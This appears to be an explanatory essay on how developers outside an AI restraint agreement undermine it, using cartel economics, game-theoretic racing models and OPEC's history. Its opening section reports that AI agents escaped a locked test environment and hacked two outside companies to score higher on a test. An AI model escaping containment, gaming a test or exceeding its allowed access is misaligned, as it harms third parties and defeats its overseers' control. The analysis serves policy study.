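# How outsiders can undermine restraint among leading AI developers

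## What restraint among AI developers is, and who stands outside it

A restraint agreement among AI developers is any understanding, voluntary or legal, under which companies limit how fast they improve their most capable models or how soon they release them. Suppose three companies make such an agreement, and a fourth does not join. All four are about equally capable. Each of the three promises to train its next model with half the computing power it had planned and to use the extra time for safety work. A year later, only the fourth company has a new model on its original schedule. Some of the others' customers and a few of their engineers have moved to it, and investors have begun to question the three companies' delay. The world's most capable model is about as capable as it would have been without the agreement.

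*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the speed of AI development, describes the difficulty this way: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better if it stops cooperating, although all would do better if they all cooperated. Axios used the term in a July 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and two months later Martin applied it to Anthropic and OpenAI in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

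Audits and penalties can deal with a signatory that cheats, but not with a developer that never joined, so a problem remains even if every signatory is honest. Incumbents are the few companies that train the most capable models and could agree to hold back. Outsiders are the developers that no restraint agreement binds, whatever their size, country or motive. The fourth company in the example is an outsider even though it is as large as the others.

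Some incumbents want restraint all the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and, as Axios reported, hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. An earlier Anthropic essay, *When AI builds itself*, raised the possibility that people could lose control of systems able to design their own successors. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

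He and others use the word "pacing" for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Martin traced the preference for pacing over a full pause to a fatalism in the industry, a belief that if someone can build a technology, someone eventually will. This is a belief about outsiders, and it also explains why the companies' offers to slow down are conditional. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depend on mutual action and to some extent on regulation.

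### Cartels, fringes and umbrellas

Economists study a similar problem in cartels. A microeconomics textbook from Macmillan defines a cartel as an agreement between firms or countries in an industry to collude on price and output and then divide up production. Members sell less than they would if they competed, which raises the price, and the higher margin more than makes up for the lost sales.

Cartels rarely include every producer. The usual model treats the outsiders as a competitive fringe, whose firms take the price set by the cartel as given and expand when it rises. No single fringe firm is big enough to move the price, so each decides only how much it can profitably sell. The cartel's high price then acts as a price umbrella, under which outsiders can sell profitably without having cut their own output. They may also charge more. The infrastructure company of the Austrian railways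 sued four lift makers, Kone, Otis, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp, in a case that reached the European Union's Court of Justice in 2012. The court had to decide whether a buyer may claim damages from a cartel's members for the inflated price that a firm outside the cartel had charged.

Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe argue in *Umbrella Effects* that firms outside a cartel expand as an ordinary response to customers the cartel has turned away, not to exploit anyone wilfully. An AI developer that keeps training while others hold back likewise needs no hostile motive. They also argue that cartels survive outsiders because those firms run short of capacity or find each additional unit more expensive than the last. If outsiders could add output without limit at constant cost, they would replace everything the cartel withheld and the price would fall back to its original level. The harm outsiders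 do, in AI as in cartels, therefore depends mostly on what limits their expansion.

Outside firms cost a cartel money even when they cannot defeat it. Teaching texts such as CCCOnline's *The Collusion Model* describe how these firms undercut the cartel and keep it from earning the full monopoly profit. Cartels sometimes fight back. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) modelled cartels that try to eliminate an outside rival, and found support for the model's predictions in a sample of cartels that the European Commission had prosecuted.

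### Where the comparison is loose

A joint pause closely resembles a cartel in legal form, though less so in its economics. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and that American courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing the justification.

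Unlike an oil cartel, which withholds the product it sells, AI developers that slow their research keep selling the models they already have. Their customers lose the improvement they would have had next year. This doesn't force prices up, so there may be no price umbrella.

Restraint on capability research could lower the prices that leading developers charge. A developer's compute is the chips, data centres and processing time it uses to train and run models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides it among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, and compute put to one use is unavailable for the others. A company that cuts capability research has compute left over. If it uses that compute to serve customers, outsiders that compete on price will find the market harder, at least until the incumbents' models begin to look old.

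Restraint attracts outsiders because the incumbents take longer to improve on their best model. An outsider that catches up can win customers who want the strongest model, staff who want to work on the most advanced systems, and investors looking for the next leader. It may also take the technical lead, which has no close counterpart in the crude oil market because one producer's barrel is much like another's.

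A restraint agreement also differs from a price cartel in its purpose. A cartel exists to raise profit, and if it controls most of the supply, it can lose some sales to firms outside it and still come out well ahead. A restraint agreement is meant to lower risk, which depends heavily on the most capable model that anyone has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the chance of a disaster as rising with the higher of two firms' capabilities, measured against the state of safety research, regardless of the lower one. One capable outsider can therefore be enough to defeat the agreement, even if everyone else keeps to it.

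Profit is close to useless for judging whether restraint is working, though it is the natural measure of a cartel's success. If the most advanced work continues outside the agreement, members might not notice the failure from their accounts. They save on research and keep selling to customers who are content with existing models, so they could stay profitable for a good while. An agreement could also do exactly what its members wanted while costing them a great deal of money.

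The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology does. A frontier model is therefore one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. When incumbents slow down, that level rises more slowly, and a developer that was some way behind can reach the frontier without speeding up.

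Restraint among AI developers has a further advantage over restraint among oil producers, which is that outsiders share the danger. A small oil producer has no reason to wish it had pumped less, but a disaster caused by AI could ruin the developer that stayed out of the agreement along with those that signed. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can give even purely selfish firms a reason to hold back. The incentive is limited, however. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a developer keeps the gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so when one company holds back, its rivals slow only part of the way.

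All of this assumes that outsiders believe in the danger, but many do not, or they suspect the people who warn of it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times concluded in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) that the American companies' real motive was to keep their dominance of the market. Fudenberg and Koh cite American critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Such suspicion is reasonable whenever competitors agree to limit themselves, given what Marshall and colleagues found about how cartels treat rivals. If incumbents protect an agreement by keeping chips or model access from outsiders, the measures look much the same whether the motive is safety or money, and an outsider that sees only a cartel will treat the agreement as an opportunity to exploit.

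The other difference is spillover, meaning knowledge or model output that passes from incumbents to outsiders and speeds them up. Outsiders learn nothing about drilling from the oil a cartel leaves in the ground, but AI developers do learn from their rivals' research, through published papers, staff who change employers, and the models themselves. One important channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its abilities for much less than the original cost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that for a company in his position "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, incumbents that slow down also give their followers less to learn from. This is probably the most important difference from the cartel model, because it allows restraint to slow outsiders down, which a price umbrella never does.

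### Who the outsiders are

Chinese labs are the outsiders that American companies and officials mention most. They want customers at home and abroad, and their government wants China to stop being second in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that would keep it in second place permanently. The labs lack compute because American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips.

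Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. They want their models to be widely used, and often hope to earn money from related services such as hosting or support. They have trouble charging for the model itself, because others can run the same copy, and they cannot take a release back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. Every other outsider can also use these releases, so an open-weight developer is both a competitor to the incumbents and a source of spillover.

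Well-funded newcomers are companies, often founded by people from the incumbents, that have raised enough money to attempt frontier work. They want to join the leaders, and a good time to try is while the leaders are holding back. They lack completed data centres, paying customers and the experience of training several generations of models, all of which take a long time and a lot of money to acquire. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

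State projects are programmes that a government runs or directs, chiefly for military strength, intelligence and independence from foreign suppliers. They can operate without customers, so commercial pressure on them is weak, and they can keep their work secret, which makes outside checks difficult. They are usually short of skilled people, because most of those who know how to train frontier models work for companies. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

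These kinds of outsider overlap a good deal. Many Chinese labs release open weights, so a measure against Chinese labs partly affects open-weight developers, and vice versa. A newcomer may publish its weights to attract attention, and a state may fund a private lab instead of building its own. A developer's status can also change. If Beijing signed an agreement that bound its companies, Chinese labs would stop being outsiders, and an American incumbent that withdrew would become one.

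### Three things outsiders can do to an agreement

When the incumbents slow down, outsiders may speed up in response, using customers, staff and money that would otherwise have gone to the incumbents. Leakage is the share of the incumbents' reduction that this expansion cancels. If the incumbents withdraw 100 units of compute from frontier research, and outsiders add 30 that they would not have added otherwise, leakage is 30 percent. At 100 percent, the agreement has moved the work to outsiders without reducing the total. Leakage is hard to measure in a field where nearly everyone is growing, because an outsider that doubles its compute during a slowdown may have planned to double it anyway.

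An outsider may overtake the incumbents, meaning that it passes their best model, even without expanding. The incumbents' lead is the time outsiders would need, at a stated speed, to reach the incumbents' present capability. If the lead is six months and the incumbents stop entirely, an outsider that continues at that speed catches up after six months, even if leakage is zero throughout. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and its warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

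Outsiders may also slow down, because less spillover reaches them, because they fear the same disaster, or because they decide to join. Leakage is then negative, and the total reduction is larger than the incumbents' own. In an illustrative scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has halted, because most of the follower's early progress came from the leader's work.

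An outsider can also slow down first and overtake later. Gan's follower slows as there is less left to borrow, but it keeps doing its own research with a growing stock of compute and eventually catches up. Someone who checked on that agreement after six months would find the outsider still behind and might reasonably conclude that the restraint had worked.

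## How outsiders erode an agreement: the economics with numbers

### A cartel and its fringe

A standard model shows how a cartel sets its price when it faces a competitive fringe of outside sellers. In the course notes *Economics 250*, Whitney applies the model to a single dominant firm, using Clorox in household bleach as the example, and adds that it also fits a cartel. At each price, the cartel subtracts the amount outsiders would sell from the amount buyers want. The difference is the residual demand, the sales left for the cartel. The cartel then chooses the price at which it earns the most from those sales.

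Suppose buyers want 100 − P units when the price is P, and each unit costs the cartel 20 to make. If its members compete, the price falls to 20 and they sell 80 units. If they collude and nobody else can produce, their best price is 60. They then sell 40 units at a profit of 40 each, for a total profit of 1,600.

Outsiders now enter the market and supply P − 20 units, which means nothing at a price of 20 and one more unit each time the price rises by 1. At a price of 60 they would supply 40 units, which is all that buyers want, and the cartel would sell nothing. The demand left for the cartel is (100 − P) − (P − 20), or 120 − 2P, and its best price is now 40. It still sells 40 units but makes only 20 on each, so its profit falls from 1,600 to 800. The outsiders sell 20 units and earn 200 without limiting their output.

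Compared with open competition, the cartel has cut its output by 40 units, from 80 to 40. Outsiders have added 20 units, offsetting half the cut (a leakage rate of 50 percent), so total output has fallen only from 80 to 60.

The general rule follows from asking what happens when the cartel withdraws one unit. Say that buyers want d fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price, and that outsiders supply s more. The price has to rise until the buyers' lower demand and the outsiders' extra supply together make up for the missing unit, which happens after an increase of 1/(s + d). Outsiders respond to that increase by supplying s/(s + d) of a unit, and so:

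leakage = s / (s + d)

In the example, s and d are both 1, so leakage is 50 percent. With straight-line demand and supply, the size of the cut doesn't affect this percentage. If the cartel withdrew all 80 units, outsiders would add 40, and leakage would still be 50 percent. In the table, only the outsiders' slope changes, and the cartel chooses its best price each time.

| Outsiders' extra supply per 1 of price (s) | Leakage | Price | Total output | Cartel profit |
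|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 50 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 800 |
| 3 | 75% | 30 | 70 | 400 |
| 9 | 90% | 24 | 76 | 160 |

The cartel sells 40 units in every row, so it always gives up the same amount of output, and the rows differ in how much of that output outsiders replace. Even in the fourth row, a profit-seeking cartel is better off, since it earns 400 and would earn nothing under competition. A group that wanted to reduce total output would have given up 40 units to lower the total by 10.

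The rule assumes that outsiders are ready to produce as soon as the price rises. In the standard diagram, as in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe*, the outsiders' cheapest unit costs more than the dominant firm's. If outsiders in the example could not produce for less than 30, the cartel would charge 42.50, outsiders would supply 12.5 units, and leakage would be about 36 percent. This handicap delays the outsiders' response but doesn't weaken it, because once the price passes 30, each further increase adds as much to their output as it would without the handicap. Outsiders can add little output in a month but can build new capacity in three years, so the same agreement tends to leak more the longer it lasts.

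Slower AI research may not raise the price of AI services. If it doesn't, the leak has to come through something else, most plausibly chips. If the incumbents cancel part of their chip orders, the price of chips falls or the waiting list shortens, and outsiders buy some of what the incumbents gave up. As before, the share they buy is the slope of their demand divided by the sum of that slope and the slope of the chip makers' supply. When factories cannot change their output, the supply slope is zero and others take every chip the incumbents give up, though not always for frontier research. Incumbents can avoid this by keeping the chips and using them for customers or safety work. An agreement that limits what members do with their chips should therefore leak less than one that limits how many they buy.

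### Who joins

So far the membership has been fixed, but if firms can choose whether to join, the price umbrella makes staying out look attractive. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues proved that when all firms have the same costs, those outside a cartel always earn more than those inside it. They quote the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

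It doesn't follow that every cartel falls apart. A firm that leaves also weakens the cartel, so the price falls, and the leaver has to compare its present profit with what an outsider would earn at the lower price. For a cartel of k firms, d'Aspremont and colleagues state two conditions:

- Internal stability: a member earns at least as much as it would outside a cartel of k − 1 firms, so no member wants to leave.
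- External stability: an outsider earns at least as much as it would inside a cartel of k + 1 firms, so no outsider wants to join.

They proved that with a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always meets both conditions. With a continuum of infinitely small firms, no cartel does, because a single departure has no effect on the price and so nothing deters members from leaving.

However, a stable cartel may be too small to matter. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many more firms the industry has. With ten firms in the example, each earns a profit of 0.1250 under competition. A member of a three-firm cartel earns 0.1279 and would earn 0.1275 if it left, so it stays. An outsider earns 0.1308 and would earn 0.1302 if it joined as the fourth member, so it stays out. This cartel raises the price by about 2 percent. Each firm would earn far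 more, 0.167, if all ten joined the cartel, but any one of them could then earn 0.197 by leaving.

D'Aspremont and colleagues concluded that stability depends on how much difference one firm's entry or exit makes, and AI developers differ from the firms in the example in this respect. If the danger depends mainly on the most capable model anywhere, a single capable developer can remove most of the safety benefit by leaving. It cannot then count on benefiting from the others' restraint, as a firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price. A developer that believes in the danger and knows that its departure would end the agreement therefore has a reason to stay. A developer that doubts the danger lacks that reason, as does one too far behind for its departure to matter yet.

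Joining can look even worse when the outsiders are large. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that firms that combine can earn lower joint profits than they did as competitors. It used a Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, knows that its output affects the price, and takes the others' output as given. The theory is about mergers, but a pact whose members act as one seller has the same effect on the market.

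Dunaway's university lecture *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (2017) gives the algebra for equal firms with constant costs and straight-line demand. In suitable units, each of N firms earns 1/(N + 1)², so each of six firms earns 1/49, or about 0.020. If three of them form a pact and act as one seller, the market has four sellers, each earning 1/25, or 0.040. Each outsider's profit therefore nearly doubles, while the pact's members split 0.040 three ways and get about 0.013 each, a third less than they earned before the pact.

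The members lose because the outsiders expand so much. The three members cut their total output from 0.43 to 0.20, and the three outsiders raise theirs from 0.43 to 0.60, so leakage is 75 percent. In this model leakage depends only on the number of outsiders. One outsider cancels half of the cut, three cancel three quarters and nine cancel nine tenths. A pact of four of the six firms still leaves its members worse off than with no pact, earning 0.016 each. Members gain only if a fifth firm joins. Each then earns 0.022, while the one firm left outside earns 0.111, five times as much. Dunaway's rule is that, for any number of equal firms, at least 80 percent have to combine before they gain.

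This result depends partly on the assumption that the pact and the outsiders choose their output at the same time. Dunaway shows that if the combined firms can commit first and the others then adjust, a merger of two firms among four is profitable and the outsiders' profits fall. In the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, even a small cartel gains a little, because it also moves first, by setting the price, and its outsiders face rising costs. *Stable cartels with Cournot fringe* also reports a result that contrasts with that of Salant and colleagues, using a model in which each firm first decides whether to join. The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers an agreement needs. It applies to firms that can expand immediately at constant cost, and few developers can do that while chips are scarce.

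Firms that combine are more likely to gain if combining saves them a large fixed expense. Dunaway puts the usual savings from mergers at 1 to 2 percent, too little to change much. AI developers that agree to skip a generation of training could save considerably more, because research takes up so much of their compute. An agreement that fails as a cartel might therefore still cost its members less than the Cournot figures imply.

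### From output to speed

For AI developers, time is a more useful measure than output. We can measure capability in months of progress at full speed, meaning the pace at which both incumbents and outsiders would advance without an agreement. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates of any real lead.

Suppose the incumbents have a lead of 8 months and agree to go at half speed, while outsiders continue at full speed. The gap closes by half a month each month, so outsiders catch up after 16 months. In general:

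months until outsiders catch up = lead / (outsiders' speed − incumbents' speed)

By month 16 the incumbents have made 8 months of progress. Without the agreement they would have reached the same capability at month 8, so the agreement has delayed it by 8 months. From then on the outsiders lead and move at full speed, so the delay stops growing no matter how long the incumbents keep their promise.

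Slowing down further doesn't lengthen the delay. If the incumbents stop altogether, outsiders catch up after 8 months, so the delay is again 8 months. As long as outsiders keep to full speed, the delay cannot exceed the lead. The incumbents may not want to use up their whole lead. If they want to be 3 months ahead when they resume full speed, they can delay by only 5 months, which takes 10 months at half speed.

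The outsiders' speed affects the result much more than the incumbents' speed does. In the table, the incumbents start 8 months ahead and go at half speed throughout.

| Outsiders' speed | Outsiders catch up after | Delay gained by then | Afterwards, at the same speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 months | 6 months | delay shrinks to zero by month 40 |
| 1.0 | 16 months | 8 months | delay stays at 8 months |
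| 0.8 | 27 months | 13 months | delay keeps growing |
| 0.5 | never | no limit | lead stays at 8 months |

With leakage (top row), outsiders catch up sooner, and after 40 months the most capable model is better than it would have been with no agreement.

If the loss of spillover slows outsiders to 0.8 of full speed, the 16 months become about 27 (third row). Their speed may change again once they are in front. They would have nobody to copy, which would slow them further, but by then they may also own enough compute to go faster on their own. In Gan's model of agreements between countries, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

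Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. With a lead of 8 months and outsiders at full speed, incumbents cannot gain even one year before the lead runs out, however much they slow down. For the delay to reach 12 months, outsiders would have to slow to about 0.83 of full speed. For 24 months, they would have to slow to two thirds, and the agreement would have to last four years. A longer lead would increase the delay in proportion. Without one, a delay as long as Amodei wants requires outsiders to slow down too.

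The arithmetic also assumes that developers move at steady speeds and don't react to each other. Incumbents that saw outsiders closing in might abandon the agreement long before month 16, and outsiders that feared the same disaster might not want to take the lead.

### When everyone shares the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, firms react in this way. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed between those limits. Disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while both firms are at or below it. The risk tends to rise the further above the threshold that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit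 grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

In the pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races. It earns more as it catches up and adds nothing to the danger, which depends only on the more capable firm. The leader may also race for a while, but at some point it may do better to stop and wait. If it waits and the follower draws level before safety has caught up, both pause until it does. They then advance together, only as fast as the safety threshold rises. The leader gives up its lead deliberately, so that its rival will have as much reason to be careful as it does.

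Whether firms behave like this depends on how the risk compares with the profit from going faster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Racing then adds half a unit of speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. But a firm that takes its rival's behaviour as given sees racing as adding 0.5 × 2, or 1, to its own profit growth.

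Their main theorem compares these two cutoffs with the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, rising risk. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever happens. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

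The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. A leader that slows down for a follower who will then cooperate reaches permanent safety. If the follower will keep racing after it draws level, the leader gains only a short safe interval and loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that slowing down in this second case is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Even this difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

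An incumbent therefore needs to know what an outsider will do when it catches up. In the model, the incumbent can rely on the follower to some extent, because the follower has the same profit function and loses just as much in a disaster. Real outsiders may not have the same profit function or lose as much. A newcomer with little revenue could have profit that grows much faster with each advance than an incumbent's, and faster growth raises both cutoffs. An outsider that thinks the danger is imaginary acts as if the hazard were zero, in which case racing is its best choice.

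*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, allows for some chance that a firm's rival is of a type that never stops. It considers conditions under which each firm would rather stop if its rival does too. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. When trust is high, two firms that would both like to stop are very unlikely to race forever. So an outsider can undermine restraint without doing anything reckless, if the incumbents think it likely enough that it would.

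Better monitoring usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that, at intermediate trust, some improvement in monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that confirmation before it stops itself. If both firms wait, neither stops first. Only much faster detection restores the equilibrium.

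Secrecy causes a different problem in the September model. If firms see a rival's progress only when it releases an AI model, months after building it, a firm can break its promise and race unobserved during that lag. If safety advances at half speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before rivals can respond. When the risk is moderate, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in the companies, but evaluators have no access to a developer that never signed the agreement.

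Both models assume that firms have identical payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Confidence that superintelligence is possible makes a pause less likely to hold, because the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner sure of itself. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which both prefer to pause. People often argue for restraint by saying that a breakthrough is close, but announcing this may therefore persuade an outsider to race.

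### Three labs and one that holds back

Gan quantifies what a single company's restraint achieves, using a model of three equal, competing labs. The labs go through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Finishing this period earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but capability research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

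When the labs race, each puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the research share drops to 0.06 percent, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

The gap is this large because a racing lab keeps the whole improvement in its chance of winning but counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. Gan measures the difference by how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, while the three labs together require only 0.0025.

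Now suppose only one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share. Its two rivals also slow down, from 50 percent to 35 percent each. The restrained lab gives up 50 percentage points and its rivals give up another 30 between them, which is negative leakage by the usual measure. Yet the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

The effect on speed is even smaller. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 20 months for a lab with a 35 percent research share, compared with 18 months at 50 percent. The takeoff period therefore ends two months later, even though one lab has nearly stopped and its rivals have cut their research by nearly a third. Pace in this model rises with the square root of research compute, so a lab must cut its research compute to a quarter to halve its speed. Compute also keeps growing, which offsets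 part of any cut.

Even the 27 percent depends on how Gan counts danger. In Gan's formula, each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab that stops removes most of its own third whatever the others do. If the two rivals had not slowed at all, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent. If only the fastest labs mattered, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the cut the rivals did make would leave the probability at about 71 percent. A company judging whether its restraint is worthwhile therefore needs to know which kind of danger it faces. Holding back reduces accidents in its own laboratory in either case, but does much less about danger from whichever lab is furthest ahead.

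The rivals' slowdown is also less dependable than it looks. Gan shows that rivals may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on how large the commercial prize is compared with the rest of a company's value. With three labs, they slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each company would have without it, and speed up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so the others don't respond to a small cut by one lab and slow down only if the cut is large.

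Gan presents this as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50 percent share. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the gap between racing and cooperation shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, so the direction of the result holds up better than its size. In the model, each lab also picks one research share and keeps it, so it cannot hold back for a year, see what its rivals do, and then adjust.

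Assuming equal labs keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what makes outsiders a separate problem. In Gan's model, a restrained lab has two rivals with the same compute and the same fear of ruin. The labs learn nothing from one another unless they publish, and in the special case where all of them publish everything at once, they slow to the common pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can always match the leader's top speed, however far behind it is and however little compute it has. These assumptions overstate the danger from outsiders that depend on borrowed knowledge or scarce chips, and understate it for outsiders that are indifferent to the risk, work in secret, or have government funding regardless of profit.

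All of these models also fix the number of firms in advance, whereas a slowdown among the leading developers may attract new ones. Gan's calculations give a rough idea of the effect of adding competitors. With two racing labs, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, the figures are 18 months and 75 percent, and with four, 14.6 months and 81 percent. Each additional lab in this comparison starts at full strength with its own compute, which no real newcomer could manage quickly. But one company's restraint gained only two months in the same model, so even a weaker entrant might cancel that gain.

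## Oil and vitamin C: two cartels that lost ground to outsiders

Five countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. By 1970 its members produced about half of the world's oil, according to *Crude oil*, a short World Bank history of the market. Prices had been low and stable for the previous forty years, largely because American regulators limited output at home and seven Western companies, the "Seven Sisters", controlled most production elsewhere. The seven could have charged more, but they feared governments would intervene. With prices that low, outsiders had little reason to drill where drilling was expensive.

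OPEC charged far more. The inflation-adjusted price of crude more than tripled in 1973–74 and doubled again in 1979–80 (Gately, 1986, *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*).

### New fields after 1973

Outsiders took several years to respond. Companies had discovered the North Sea and Alaskan fields in the late 1960s, but they still had to build the platforms and pipelines. Output outside OPEC grew slowly until 1976, and by 1978 most analysts had decided that OPEC could keep the price where it was.

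The new oil then came from Alaska, Mexico, the North Sea and many smaller producers. Alaska, the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea together supplied 2.2 percent of the world's oil in 1975 and 14 percent in 1985. Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman doubled their combined output between 1979 and 1985. High prices did much less to raise output where producers had no new fields to develop. The United States outside Alaska produced 25 percent less oil in 1985 than in 1970.

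World demand for oil also fell by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983, as importing countries tightened fuel-efficiency standards, switched to other fuels and went through a recession.

By Gately's figures, demand for OPEC's oil fell by 12 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1985, while total demand for oil fell by only 5 to 7 million. Outsiders supplied the difference, replacing about half of what OPEC gave up. This estimate of leakage is rough, because some of the new fields would have opened anyway and the recession explains part of the fall in demand.

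Few forecasters predicted this. In 1980–81 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University compared ten prominent models of the oil market. All but one underestimated how much oil outsiders could add in the next few years, and only that one projected anything like the actual fall in demand for OPEC's oil. Others had made the opposite mistake. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1974 that the Arab producers could not hold the price at $10 a barrel for long even if they cut their output to zero, but it stayed above $10 for about twelve years.

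### Why Saudi Arabia stopped cutting

OPEC set production quotas for the first time in March 1982. Saudi Arabia became the swing producer, the member that adjusts its own output to hold the price. Saudi output peaked at 10.3 million barrels a day in 1981, according to Time, and had fallen to 2 million by the summer of 1985.

Other members often ignored their quotas. The CIA reported in 1985 that 12 of the 13 members had recently produced at or above their limits, and that Iran had quickly made up for a Saudi cut in April. Saudi Arabia lost as much when a buyer switched to Iran as when one switched to Norway. But every member produced at least a fifth less in 1985 than in 1979, so cheating mostly meant cutting too little, and the oil that displaced OPEC's came from outside the cartel.

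The policy became very expensive. OPEC's revenue in 1983–85 was less than half its 1980–81 level, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had cut the most, lost the most. Chalabi, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook*, said the Saudis could no longer act as swing producer because they had lost income and market share and had problems with the natural gas that comes up with their oil. Gately added a longer-term reason. Most Persian Gulf producers had enough oil to keep pumping at 1985 rates for more than a century, so they had the most to lose if high prices led customers to switch permanently to other fuels.

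In September 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says* described new Saudi contracts with Exxon, Texaco and Mobil that tied the price of crude to the value of the products refined from it. This made Saudi oil $2 to $3 cheaper than its $28 list price. In December, OPEC as a whole agreed to seek a larger market share. Its output rose by about 4 million barrels a day between August 1985 and the middle of 1986, and the price fell to about $12. Saudi revenue barely changed because the kingdom sold much more oil, but most other members lost heavily.

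Gately simulated how long demand for OPEC's oil would have taken to recover at different prices. If OPEC had kept the price at $26 a barrel, demand would not have returned to a normal 25 million barrels a day until 1997, and Saudi Arabia and its neighbours would have had to hold back production for another ten years. At $18 the recovery would have come in 1994, and at $10 in 1990.

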